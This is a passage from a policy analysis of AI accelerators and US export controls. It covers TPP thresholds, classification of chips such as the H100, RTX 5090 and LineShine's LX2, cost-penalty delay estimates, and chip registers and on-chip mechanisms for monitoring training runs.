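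Distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's outputs, has similar needs once the developer has those outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. MiniMax needed only access to Claude, not the chips Anthropic had used to train it.

### Which work needs accelerators

| Kind of work | Main limits | How well substitutes serve | Are accelerators necessary? |
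|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Arithmetic | Well, on gaming cards or recent CPUs | No |
| Large experiments and final pretraining | Arithmetic, memory and links | Slowly at GPT-4's scale, very poorly at Grok 4's | Economically for most developers, competitively for all |
| Reinforcement learning on large models | Memory bandwidth for attempts, arithmetic and links for updates | Fairly well for attempts, poorly for updates | Competitively |
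| Fine-tuning and distillation | Memory size | Well up to tens of billions of parameters | No, but distillation needs access to a stronger model |
| Running a model for one user | Memory size and bandwidth | Well for small models, slowly for the largest | No |
| Serving millions of users or agents | Memory bandwidth, arithmetic for prompts, delay | At several times the cost and much lower speed | Competitively, and economically where margins are thin |

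None of this work strictly requires accelerators, but a frontier developer has to do nearly all of it, and quickly. Someone who only wants to adapt or run an existing model can usually avoid the work for which accelerators matter most.

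## Which chips do export rules cover, and where do they draw the line?

Exporters must know whether a chip needs a licence before they ship it, so a rule against selling AI accelerators to China must define them in terms that anyone can check against a datasheet. The United States does so in entry 3A090 of its export control list, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. The entry classifies chips by two measurements and by their purpose.

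### Arithmetic, density and purpose

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. Datasheets count each of these as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest result counts. The rate must be for dense matrices, not the higher rate that manufacturers advertise for matrices with many zeros.

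The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations, so a chip reaches the threshold at 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia's A100 from 2020, with a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, is just above it at 4,992.

A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer replace one large chip with several small ones. The entry therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The two measurements define two tiers:

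| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt, whatever its performance density, if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

Some chips the entry covers can still go to China under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). It applies to lower-tier data-centre chips and to chips at or above 4,800 that are not meant for data centres. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) explains that the exporter notifies BIS and waits 25 days to hear whether it may use the exception.

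BIS changed related rules in November 2026. The summary in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists new duties for chip factories and data centres but no change to these thresholds.

### Classifying real chips

The table shows how the test applies to an H100, a top gaming card, two server CPUs with matrix units, and the LX2 processor from LineShine. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

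| Chip | Speed × bits = TPP | Performance density | For data centres? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | About 19 | Yes | Upper tier |
| RTX 5090 | 838 × 8 = 6,704 | About 9 | No | Upper tier, NAC possible |
| 32-core CPU at 2.5 GHz | 82 × 16 ≈ 1,300 | Not needed | Yes | Not covered |
| 128-core CPU at 2 GHz | 262 × 16 ≈ 4,200 | Probably about 2 | Yes | Lower tier, NAC possible |
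| LX2 | 960 × 8 = 7,680 | Not needed | Yes | Upper tier, if the speed is dense |

Nvidia publishes two 8-bit speeds for the RTX 5090. The card reaches 419 trillion FLOP/s when it keeps running totals at 32 bits, the usual choice for training, and 838 trillion when it keeps them at 16. The TPP formula uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, not of the running totals, so the faster speed sets the card's TPP. As a result, the H100's TPP is only 2.4 times the RTX 5090's, although the H100 is 4.7 times as fast at 16-bit training arithmetic.

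Whether the rules cover the RTX 4090D, which CSET lists among the chips that Nvidia cut down for China, depends on the purpose it is marketed for. Its TPP of about 4,700 is low enough to exempt it as a gaming card, but its density of nearly 8 would put it in the upper tier if Nvidia marketed the same chip for data centres.

The 128-core CPU's tier depends on which clock speed is used. Intel's 128-core chip has a base speed of 2 GHz but can run all its cores at up to 3.2 GHz, which would raise its TPP to about 6,700 and put it in the upper tier. CSET uses the higher speed where a manufacturer publishes one, because the regulation requires the theoretical maximum, but it notes that BIS has not settled which speed to use.

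The LX2 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer*, which lists 240 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 960 trillion at 8 bits without specifying whether they are dense. The 16-bit speed gives a TPP of only 3,840. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so a fourfold rise might mean that the 8-bit figure assumes many zeros. But it also fits dense arithmetic. The LX2's matrix units work on 8 × 8 blocks of 64-bit numbers, which implies 512-bit inputs. Arm's instruction for 8-bit integers combines two such inputs in 1,024 multiplications and as many additions. At one instruction per cycle, the chip's speed would be

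304 cores × 2,048 operations × 1.55 billion cycles a second ≈ 965 trillion operations a second

The published figure is therefore probably dense, which would put the LX2 in the upper tier. If the figure is not dense, the TPP is 3,840 and the chip is still almost certainly in the lower tier. Its performance density would be 2.2 even if each of its two compute dies were as large as a factory can print, about 860 square millimetres.

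### CPUs that the rule caught by accident

BIS probably did not mean to regulate CPUs. The entry lists GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and several other kinds of chip, but not CPUs. CSET points out that BIS did name CPUs in a separate, milder control that it updated at the same time. But the listed types are only examples, and any chip above the thresholds needs a licence.

CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs that can speed up AI work. Tesla's D1 and three Prodigy CPUs from the American company Tachyum appeared to need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre CPUs appeared to qualify for the NAC licence exception. The Xeons are the clearest evidence that the rules reach general-purpose CPUs, since Tesla built the D1 to train neural networks and it is only loosely a CPU.

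Some CPUs cross the line because CPU makers have been adding matrix units. CSET expected more to cross it as these units improved, and it cited companies already using CPUs instead of accelerators for inference. Alibaba Cloud advertised Intel's Xeons as an alternative for running models, and the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with them for some applications. CSET knew of no one who was mainly using such CPUs for training.

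A manufacturer can fairly easily remove a CPU from the list by switching off its matrix units. Without them, the 128-core CPU has a TPP of about 520 and still runs ordinary programs at full speed. Intel disabled a set of vector instructions on its 2021 desktop CPUs in a similar way, at first in software and later permanently in the hardware. Nvidia can't do the same with an accelerator, because customers buy accelerators for their arithmetic.

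### Is there a loophole for CPUs?

LineShine's CPU, the LX2, meets the legal definition, so an American company would need a licence to sell such a chip to China. LineShine still prompted the opposite complaint in 2026, that rules focused on GPUs leave a loophole for CPUs, and the Tom's Hardware headline about China "bypassing" GPU bans suggests the same. The LX2 appears to be a domestic product, so there was probably no sale for BIS to refuse. The supercomputing centre has not disclosed who developed it, but the candidates that Tom's Hardware names are all Chinese. Adding "CPU" to the entry would have changed nothing, and the rules would not have stopped a Chinese accelerator such as Huawei's Ascend either.

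American rules do cover some domestic projects in other ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a control on items intended for a supercomputer in China. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with a combined speed of at least 0.1 EFLOP/s at 64 bits in a space of about 1,200 cubic metres. Roughly 12,000 of the 128-core CPUs would reach that speed using their vector units alone. A supplier may therefore need a licence for ordinary processors if they are intended for such a machine.

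Under the 2025 text, chip factories outside China must also presume that any logic chip made with 16-nanometre or newer technology is an upper-tier data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorised certifies the chip's performance, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The presumption covers advanced CPUs as well as accelerators. This largely resolves one of CSET's objections to an earlier warning sign for factories, which required both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors and so would have missed most CPUs. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers based in China or owned by companies there.

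To control chips made inside China, the United States mainly restricts the inputs, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Entry 3A090 covers memory that supplies more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Each HBM stack in an H100 supplies about 6 (about 670 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres), while the memory chips in a gaming card supply less than 1. A seller needs a licence to send stacks above that threshold to China by themselves, but HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for the processor. The control would apply equally to memory for an Ascend and for an LX2.

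Chipmaking equipment is the other main input. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Congress that controls on this equipment are the most decisive leverage the United States has (McGuire (2025)). He argued that nobody can make advanced chips without equipment from the United States and its allies, and that this equipment is unusually hard for China to replace. He also conceded that the controls were not working well enough, and LineShine is evidence of this.

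BIS also claims some authority over finished Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that Ascend and similar chips were probably made in breach of American rules. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) explains that companies in any country could therefore face penalties for using them. The risk of penalties may deter a buyer in Europe or the Gulf, but a Chinese state laboratory has little reason to fear them.

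### How the line has moved

The October 2022 version of entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test and added performance density. *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (Mondaq, 2023) quotes BIS's aim of stopping buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Nvidia then designed the H20, which does 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, giving it a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its performance density is about 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2.

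The H20 also showed that TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can answer a single user. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but reads 4 terabytes a second from memory, against the H100's 3.35, so it can answer a single user about a fifth faster. IFP's *The H20 Problem* objected that three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, enough to more than double China's stock. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, then allowed sales to resume that summer.

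The rules on memory and chipmaking equipment tightened over the same period. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes new limits on equipment for making certain chips below 16 nanometres. In December 2024 BIS began restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and extended the equipment rules to more foreign-made machines that depend on American technology. It also added 140 companies and organisations to its blacklist, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*.

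Policy on the chips themselves then loosened. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued that January to require licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse every licence for China, and it now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026).

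### The position in late 2026

| Item | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X and weaker chips in 3A090 | Case-by-case decision, with conditions |
| Nvidia B200, B300 and newer accelerators | BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more | NAC possible |
| Gaming cards below 4,800 | No licence needed under 3A090 |
| HBM sold separately | Licence needed |
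| Equipment for advanced chipmaking | Licence needed for a long list of machines |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, so it is well within the January limits. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test every shipment. The total TPP of the chips sent to China may be no more than half the total TPP of the same model sold to customers in the United States. Nvidia would find that condition hard to meet for the H20, which it made for the Chinese market. But the H20 is below the ordinary thresholds, and any licence requirement for it comes from separate instructions to Nvidia.

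Blackwell chips are far above the limits. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the B200 at 36,000 and the B300 at 54,000. The B30A, a cut-down chip that Nvidia planned, would have about half the B300's performance, or 27,000, so it would also face a presumption of refusal.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that these rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI computing. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this trade. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre, or linked group of them, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, which would take about two years to train GPT-4 at 40% utilisation. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States.

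Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American or approved buyers. The rule also exempts computing that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or content for users. That exemption depends on how the buyer uses the chips, which is harder to check than their speed.

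### What a wider or narrower line would catch

The exemption for chips not meant for data centres leaves some useful hardware uncontrolled. Nvidia's RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600, so anyone may ship it to China without a licence under 3A090, and five of them together exceed the TPP of an H100. Removing the exemption would restrict much more than the top gaming cards. The RTX 5070, a mid-range card with a launch price of $549, has a TPP of about 2,000 and a density of 7.5, which would put it in the upper tier with the H100.

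CSET describes a similar choice over CPUs. If BIS exempted them, Chinese companies could run models on American CPUs and save their scarce accelerators for training. If BIS continues to control them, Chinese customers may switch to domestic CPUs for fear of losing access to American ones, and Intel, which earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, could lose sales. Controls would also affect scientists and ordinary businesses, since they buy the same server processors. The problem grows each year that the thresholds stay fixed, because the fastest CPUs have now reached 4,800, the level of the best accelerators in 2020.

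Memory bandwidth could separate these chips more clearly. The 128-core CPU and the RTX 5090 both read less than 2 terabytes a second, while the H100 and the LX2 both read more than 3. If BIS controlled only chips that exceed both a TPP of 4,800 and a bandwidth of 3 terabytes a second, the rule would no longer cover the CPU and the gaming card but would still cover the other two. However, it would also exempt the kind of card on which Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B, and Nvidia could again avoid controls by slowing one feature of a chip without reducing its arithmetic speed, as it did with the H800.

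## If substitutes exist at a higher price, what does denying accelerators achieve?

The United States can slow Chinese AI developers by denying them accelerators even if other hardware could do the same work. A developer whose substitutes cost ten times as much for the same useful computation can afford only a tenth as much training. It can still build the model it wants, but only after better algorithms and data have cut the compute needed tenfold.

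### From a higher price to a delay

For a developer with a fixed budget, the wait is roughly

delay in years ≈ ln(cost penalty) ÷ ln(yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability)

The delays below are illustrative arithmetic and not published forecasts. At a threefold yearly fall, the compute needed drops ninefold in two years, so a tenfold penalty takes slightly longer than that to cancel out. Estimates of the yearly fall vary widely, and the delay varies with them:

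| Yearly fall in compute needed | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.9 years | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 3-fold | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 0.3 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

Each further tenfold increase in the penalty adds the same delay. Even a thousandfold penalty, the top of CSET's range for specialised chips, would cause a delay of only about six years at the threefold rate. The 50% premium that IFP estimated for training on H200s instead of B300s would cause a delay of just about four months.

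The formula assumes that the developer can buy as much substitute hardware as it can pay for, which is often untrue. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would. A shortfall of that size would delay a developer by roughly three years, however large its budget. China's delay would be shorter because it also has chips from earlier years. A limited power supply also delays a developer, because substitutes usually need more electricity for the same work.

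Subsidies shorten the delay. If a government pays half the cost, a tenfold penalty becomes fivefold for the developer, and the wait falls from 2.1 years to 1.5. IFP expected the Chinese government to cover part of the extra cost of H200s, and its scenarios included subsidies of up to $15 billion.

A developer can also avoid much of the wait by starting from an open model or by distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese developers using American models' outputs to work around a growing shortage of computing power.

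### Reaching a capability late, and staying behind

The frontier advances while the developer catches up. Suppose a developer has the $490 million that Grok 4's training is estimated to have cost, but pays ten times as much per FLOP. It can afford about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at the threefold annual rate it would match Grok 4 after 2.1 years. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will by then use about 29 times as much compute as Grok 4's did.

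A developer that increases its spending as fast as its rivals stays closer. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows about 15-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute is therefore ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years behind, or about ten months. But the gap never closes, and every year the developer has only a tenth as much compute for training, experiments and running models.

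Whether the delay or the lasting gap matters more depends on the purpose of the controls. A delay helps a government that wants time to prepare for a dangerous capability, even if the other side eventually gets that capability, while a government that wants a military or commercial lead needs the gap to last. The gap also affects how widely a country can use a capability it already has, since a tenth of the compute runs about a tenth as many AI agents. IFP argues that this will matter more as companies use AI systems to speed up AI research.

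### A tenfold penalty by 2027?

The best-known projection of the penalty comes from Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, another CNAS report. He projected that by 2027, developers confined to older, export-compliant chips would pay roughly ten times as much for training as developers with the latest chips. He assumed that the restricted developers would be stuck at the hardware of 2020, when Nvidia released the A100, while performance per dollar for everyone else doubled every 2.1 years. Seven years of that gives

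2^(7 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 10

The same rate gives the earlier penalties in his projection, which are twofold in 2022, nearly fourfold in 2024 and fivefold in 2025. A frontier model that cost $650 million in 2025 would have cost a restricted developer more than $3 billion.

Scharre also assumes that the United States keeps its 2023 threshold, that the controls are "maximally effective", and that China makes no better chips of its own, so he treats the projected cost as an upper bound. But he also assumes that a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them for longer, which he acknowledges understates the engineering difficulties.

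He expected the resulting delay to be short. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, restricted developers reach a given capability two to three years after the frontier does. The delay formula gives 2.3 years for a tenfold penalty, which is within that range. At his rates, the penalty doubles every 25 months and algorithmic progress offsets each doubling in 8.4 months, so each year of denial adds about four months to the delay.

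One of Scharre's examples appears to understate a restricted developer's costs. In it, algorithmic progress alone cuts the cost of matching a 2026 frontier model from over $10 billion to about $50 million by 2030. At the rate of algorithmic progress he states, the cost would fall only to about $190 million. The $50 million figure fits algorithmic and hardware progress combined, but the developer in the example has no access to the better hardware.

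### What has happened since

Neither the fixed threshold nor the perfect enforcement lasted. The United States began to consider H200 sales case by case in January 2026. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Deliveries may have been much smaller. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them. Those sales would amount to about 90,000 chips at $27,000 each, the price implied by Chinese orders for H200s.

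Chinese developers also obtained smuggled chips and rented computing time abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing capacity equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Renting chips abroad supplied about another quarter of China's AI computing power in 2026, according to an IFP estimate cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, though ChinaTalk puts the share at two-fifths. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

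The penalty for using only Chinese chips may nevertheless be close to Scharre's projection. At IFP's prices, Huawei's Ascend 910C offers about 60% as much arithmetic per dollar as a B300. Meituan's reported speed for LongCat-2.0 implies that it got about a fifth as much useful arithmetic from each chip as DeepSeek got from each H800. If Meituan used 910Cs, and a B300 cluster could match DeepSeek's utilisation, the penalty would be a factor of between six and seven. Scharre's formula gives about seven for 2026. The agreement is partly luck, because Huawei's chips are better than he assumed but developers have more trouble using them fully, and these differences offset each other.

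The lag in capability is much shorter than two to three years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work. Following American work includes distillation, copying methods that American companies have shown to work, and training on similar data and tasks.

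The difference in computing power alone would suggest a somewhat longer lag than the one observed. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If the frontier improves 15-fold a year, that gap corresponds to a lag of about 12 months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study from a China-focused research firm, gives a ratio of about six for 2027 before any tightening of enforcement, or a lag of eight months. These comparisons are crude because a country's total computing power is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. But they fit ChinaTalk's view that following other developers has saved China a good deal of time.

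The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres will test the effect of denial more directly. *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (VOA, 2026) cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot, who said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. A source told Reuters that the rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally expected in November, until 2027 or later. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could widen to nine months. So far these are predictions, several from anonymous sources, and the rule gives existing suppliers until February 2027 to obtain permission.

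### Does denial encourage substitutes?

The main objection to the controls is that they become less effective over time. When Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei gains customers, revenue to spend on better chips, and engineers who learn to use its software. As its chips improve, the controls add less cost and delay.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the most prominent critic of the controls. Rhodium Group places him among those who argue that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* reports that in November 2025 he also argued that cheap, subsidised electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient domestic chips and stay competitive. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, made a similar case for selling H200s, saying that dependence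 on American hardware could discourage Chinese competitors from developing their own, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026).

LineShine gives the objection some support. Peddie argues in *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* that China got around the controls by scaling up CPUs. According to Dongarra (2026), development of the hardware started in 2023, the year after the first American controls on AI chips. Ling (2026) reports in *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine* that the deputy director of the centre that runs LineShine claims complete independence from foreign technology, from the hardware to the core software. Meituan and China Telecom have since reported training large language models on Chinese accelerators.

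During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to their rivals through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The restrictions delayed those countries' technological development but didn't prevent it. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites this precedent and concludes that governments should expect export controls to slow China but not stop it.

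It is harder to show that the chip controls caused China's investment. China's new Sunway supercomputer, which also has no GPUs, was reportedly running by March 2021, before the controls on AI chips began. American restrictions on other semiconductor technology were already in force and may have encouraged the project. But China has also pursued self-reliance when it could buy American chips. In January 2026, soon after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, Chinese officials limited purchases to special circumstances such as university research, although Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million of the chips for more than $54 billion.

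IFP draws on this pattern to argue against sales. It expects Beijing to keep buying domestic chips through procurement rules whatever the United States does, and Chinese factories to fall well short of demand. Imported Nvidia chips would then add to China's computing power without replacing many of Huawei's. Sales would therefore keep China dependent only if Beijing let its companies rely on American chips.

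### How scarce the substitutes are

Supporters of the controls reply that China cannot make enough substitutes to close the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, generously assumes that Huawei's production will rise from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is growing faster. David Feith makes the same argument in a 2026 paper for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, citing IFP's forecast that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much computing capacity as American companies that year.

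A small supply of chips is less useful for frontier training when it is split among many developers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* made this argument about Huawei's target of 400,000 Ascend chips for 2025, and added that frequent defects made large runs even harder. Meituan's 50,000-chip run shows that one company can now assemble a large cluster, though a cluster that size would still need years to repeat Grok 4's training.

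LineShine adds little to China's total computing capacity. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists its LX2 processor at 690 watts. An H100 uses about the same power but is four times as fast with 16-bit numbers. Together, LineShine's processors match the peak 16-bit speed of about 11,000 H100s. The Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter of 2026 had roughly eight times that capacity.

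Chinese production may grow, however, and Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much depends on it. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms:

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent American computing through approved companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
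| Strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 12 | 17 | 5 |

For any given rate of growth in Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a larger lead. If the objection is right, however, strict enforcement also speeds up that growth. If it turned slow growth into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be five to one whether or not enforcement was strict, though the controls would still have widened the lead in 2027.

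Much of the disagreement is therefore about how valuable a lead of a few years is. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls believe that AI systems may soon build their own successors, and that the United States has limited time to use its advantage in computing. On that view, a large lead in 2027 could be decisive even if it shrinks by 2030. Huang and others see such automation as another step in ordinary AI development, which would make a temporary lead less valuable and lost sales harder to justify. Rhodium Group expects American policy to follow a muddled path between these two views.

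### Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory

The distinction between accelerators and CPUs matters much less for the inputs to chipmaking. The LX2 is a CPU, but like an accelerator it needs advanced processor dies and HBM. Nobody has confirmed which factory makes it. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* calls SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process the obvious candidate, because China cannot use TSMC's factories or buy extreme-ultraviolet machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes processor dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

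If SMIC makes both chips, building more LX2 CPUs leaves less of China's scarce manufacturing capacity for Ascends. It also worsens the HBM shortage, since LX2s need more HBM than H100s do for the same training speed. Controls on equipment and memory therefore limit the total computing power China can build, whichever kind of chip it chooses. A rule that covered only accelerators, unlike a limit on these inputs, would give China a reason to make more CPUs with matrix units.

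The Council on Foreign Relations attributes SMIC's failure to move beyond 7 nanometres to American and allied equipment controls. But factories can still make more chips with older processes. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC's capacity will soon stop being the main limit on Ascend production, which would make HBM more important. *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, from the market research firm TrendForce, still describes China's access to advanced manufacturing, HBM and advanced chip packaging as severely constrained.

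Controls on inputs cannot replace controls on finished chips, because they don't stop American firms from shipping China finished products such as Nvidia's H200 or server CPUs with matrix units. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also don't affect gaming cards and ordinary CPUs, which don't use it. Controls on chipmaking equipment affect far more than AI, because the same machines make processors for phones and other products.

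Controls on chipmaking equipment may also encourage substitutes, though probably more slowly. American Affairs, a policy journal, predicts that Chinese toolmakers will face heavy pressure to improve their machines, and Chinese factories will face pressure to use them in commercial production, increasingly because of competition over AI. By Scharre's figures, companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment, so China has few other foreign suppliers. The controls therefore also depend on all three governments continuing to enforce them. Scharre expected China to develop its own equipment eventually, but thought the controls could restrict its access to large-scale computing for at least several years.

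## What does the answer mean for chip monitoring, on-chip controls and international agreements?

Export controls work by raising a rival's costs, so they still achieve something if substitutes exist at ten times the price. Monitoring is different. A government that watches only accelerators learns nothing about a training run on other hardware, however inefficient that hardware is. What matters is how much capacity lies outside the monitored set:

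largest run that could go unseen ≈ unmonitored chips × useful FLOP/s per chip × time available

A cost penalty lowers the useful speed of substitutes, so it limits the size of an unseen run but doesn't make the run visible.

### Registers of chips and their owners

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out a plan for checking training runs with the help of a register. Governments would follow each accelerator from the factory to its owner and record every resale. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometres or better, so there were few places to start counting. The checks would then work as follows:

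1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the neural network in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register and read their snapshots.
4. The developer shows which run produced each snapshot, and inspectors test the claim by repeating short stretches of training on a cluster that both sides trust.

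Inspectors need only a small sample. If a share f of an owner's chips hold snapshots from a forbidden run, then

chance that n random inspections find one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When f is 10%, 44 random inspections give a 99% chance of detection, even if the owner has a million chips. But inspectors cannot select a chip that is missing from the register.

The plan therefore assumes that large training runs use registered accelerators. Shavit calls these chips "effectively necessary" for the largest runs if the developer wants to avoid a large efficiency penalty. He excludes personal devices from the plan and acknowledges that the system can reliably detect only runs above a certain size, because some other hardware would also be unmonitored. This includes chips not designed for AI and older accelerators that lack the required security features. Step 4 also needs more research, because nobody has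 a provably secure way to stop a developer from presenting a false record.

Factory inspectors could also count CPUs such as LineShine's LX2, because the same plants can make both advanced accelerators and advanced CPUs. But China would have to let the inspectors in. A secret factory would be very hard to build, and Sastry and colleagues doubt that anyone could make untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art.

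### Mechanisms built into chips

A register records who owns a chip, while an on-chip mechanism can also restrict what the owner does with it. Sastry and colleagues describe a digital licence, held by a small security processor on the chip, that a regulator would renew periodically. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop. They also describe a networking limit that would let chips exchange data at full speed within an approved group but only slowly with chips outside it. They warn that attackers could use a remote off switch to disable important computing infrastructure, and suggest such controls only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

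These mechanisms require more of the hardware than a register does. A regulator can register an existing CPU but can't easily add a tamper-resistant licence to it. A state that designs its own processors would include such a licence only if it had agreed to. Networking limits also suit accelerators better, because many CPU clusters and gaming cards use ordinary networks that businesses need for other purposes. Shavit suggests that governments could regulate high-capacity network switches if training on consumer chips became practical. That would work for any type of chip, but it would affect many data centres that do no AI training.

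Usage limits on consumer hardware have a precedent. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then had to restore the limit after one of its own software releases removed it. A mechanism that rival states could trust would have to be much more secure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree widely about whether anyone can build one. Some expect production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while others think such a mechanism is impossible.

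Location checks are simpler, and the United States is close to requiring them. A server at a known place can send a coded message to a chip and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

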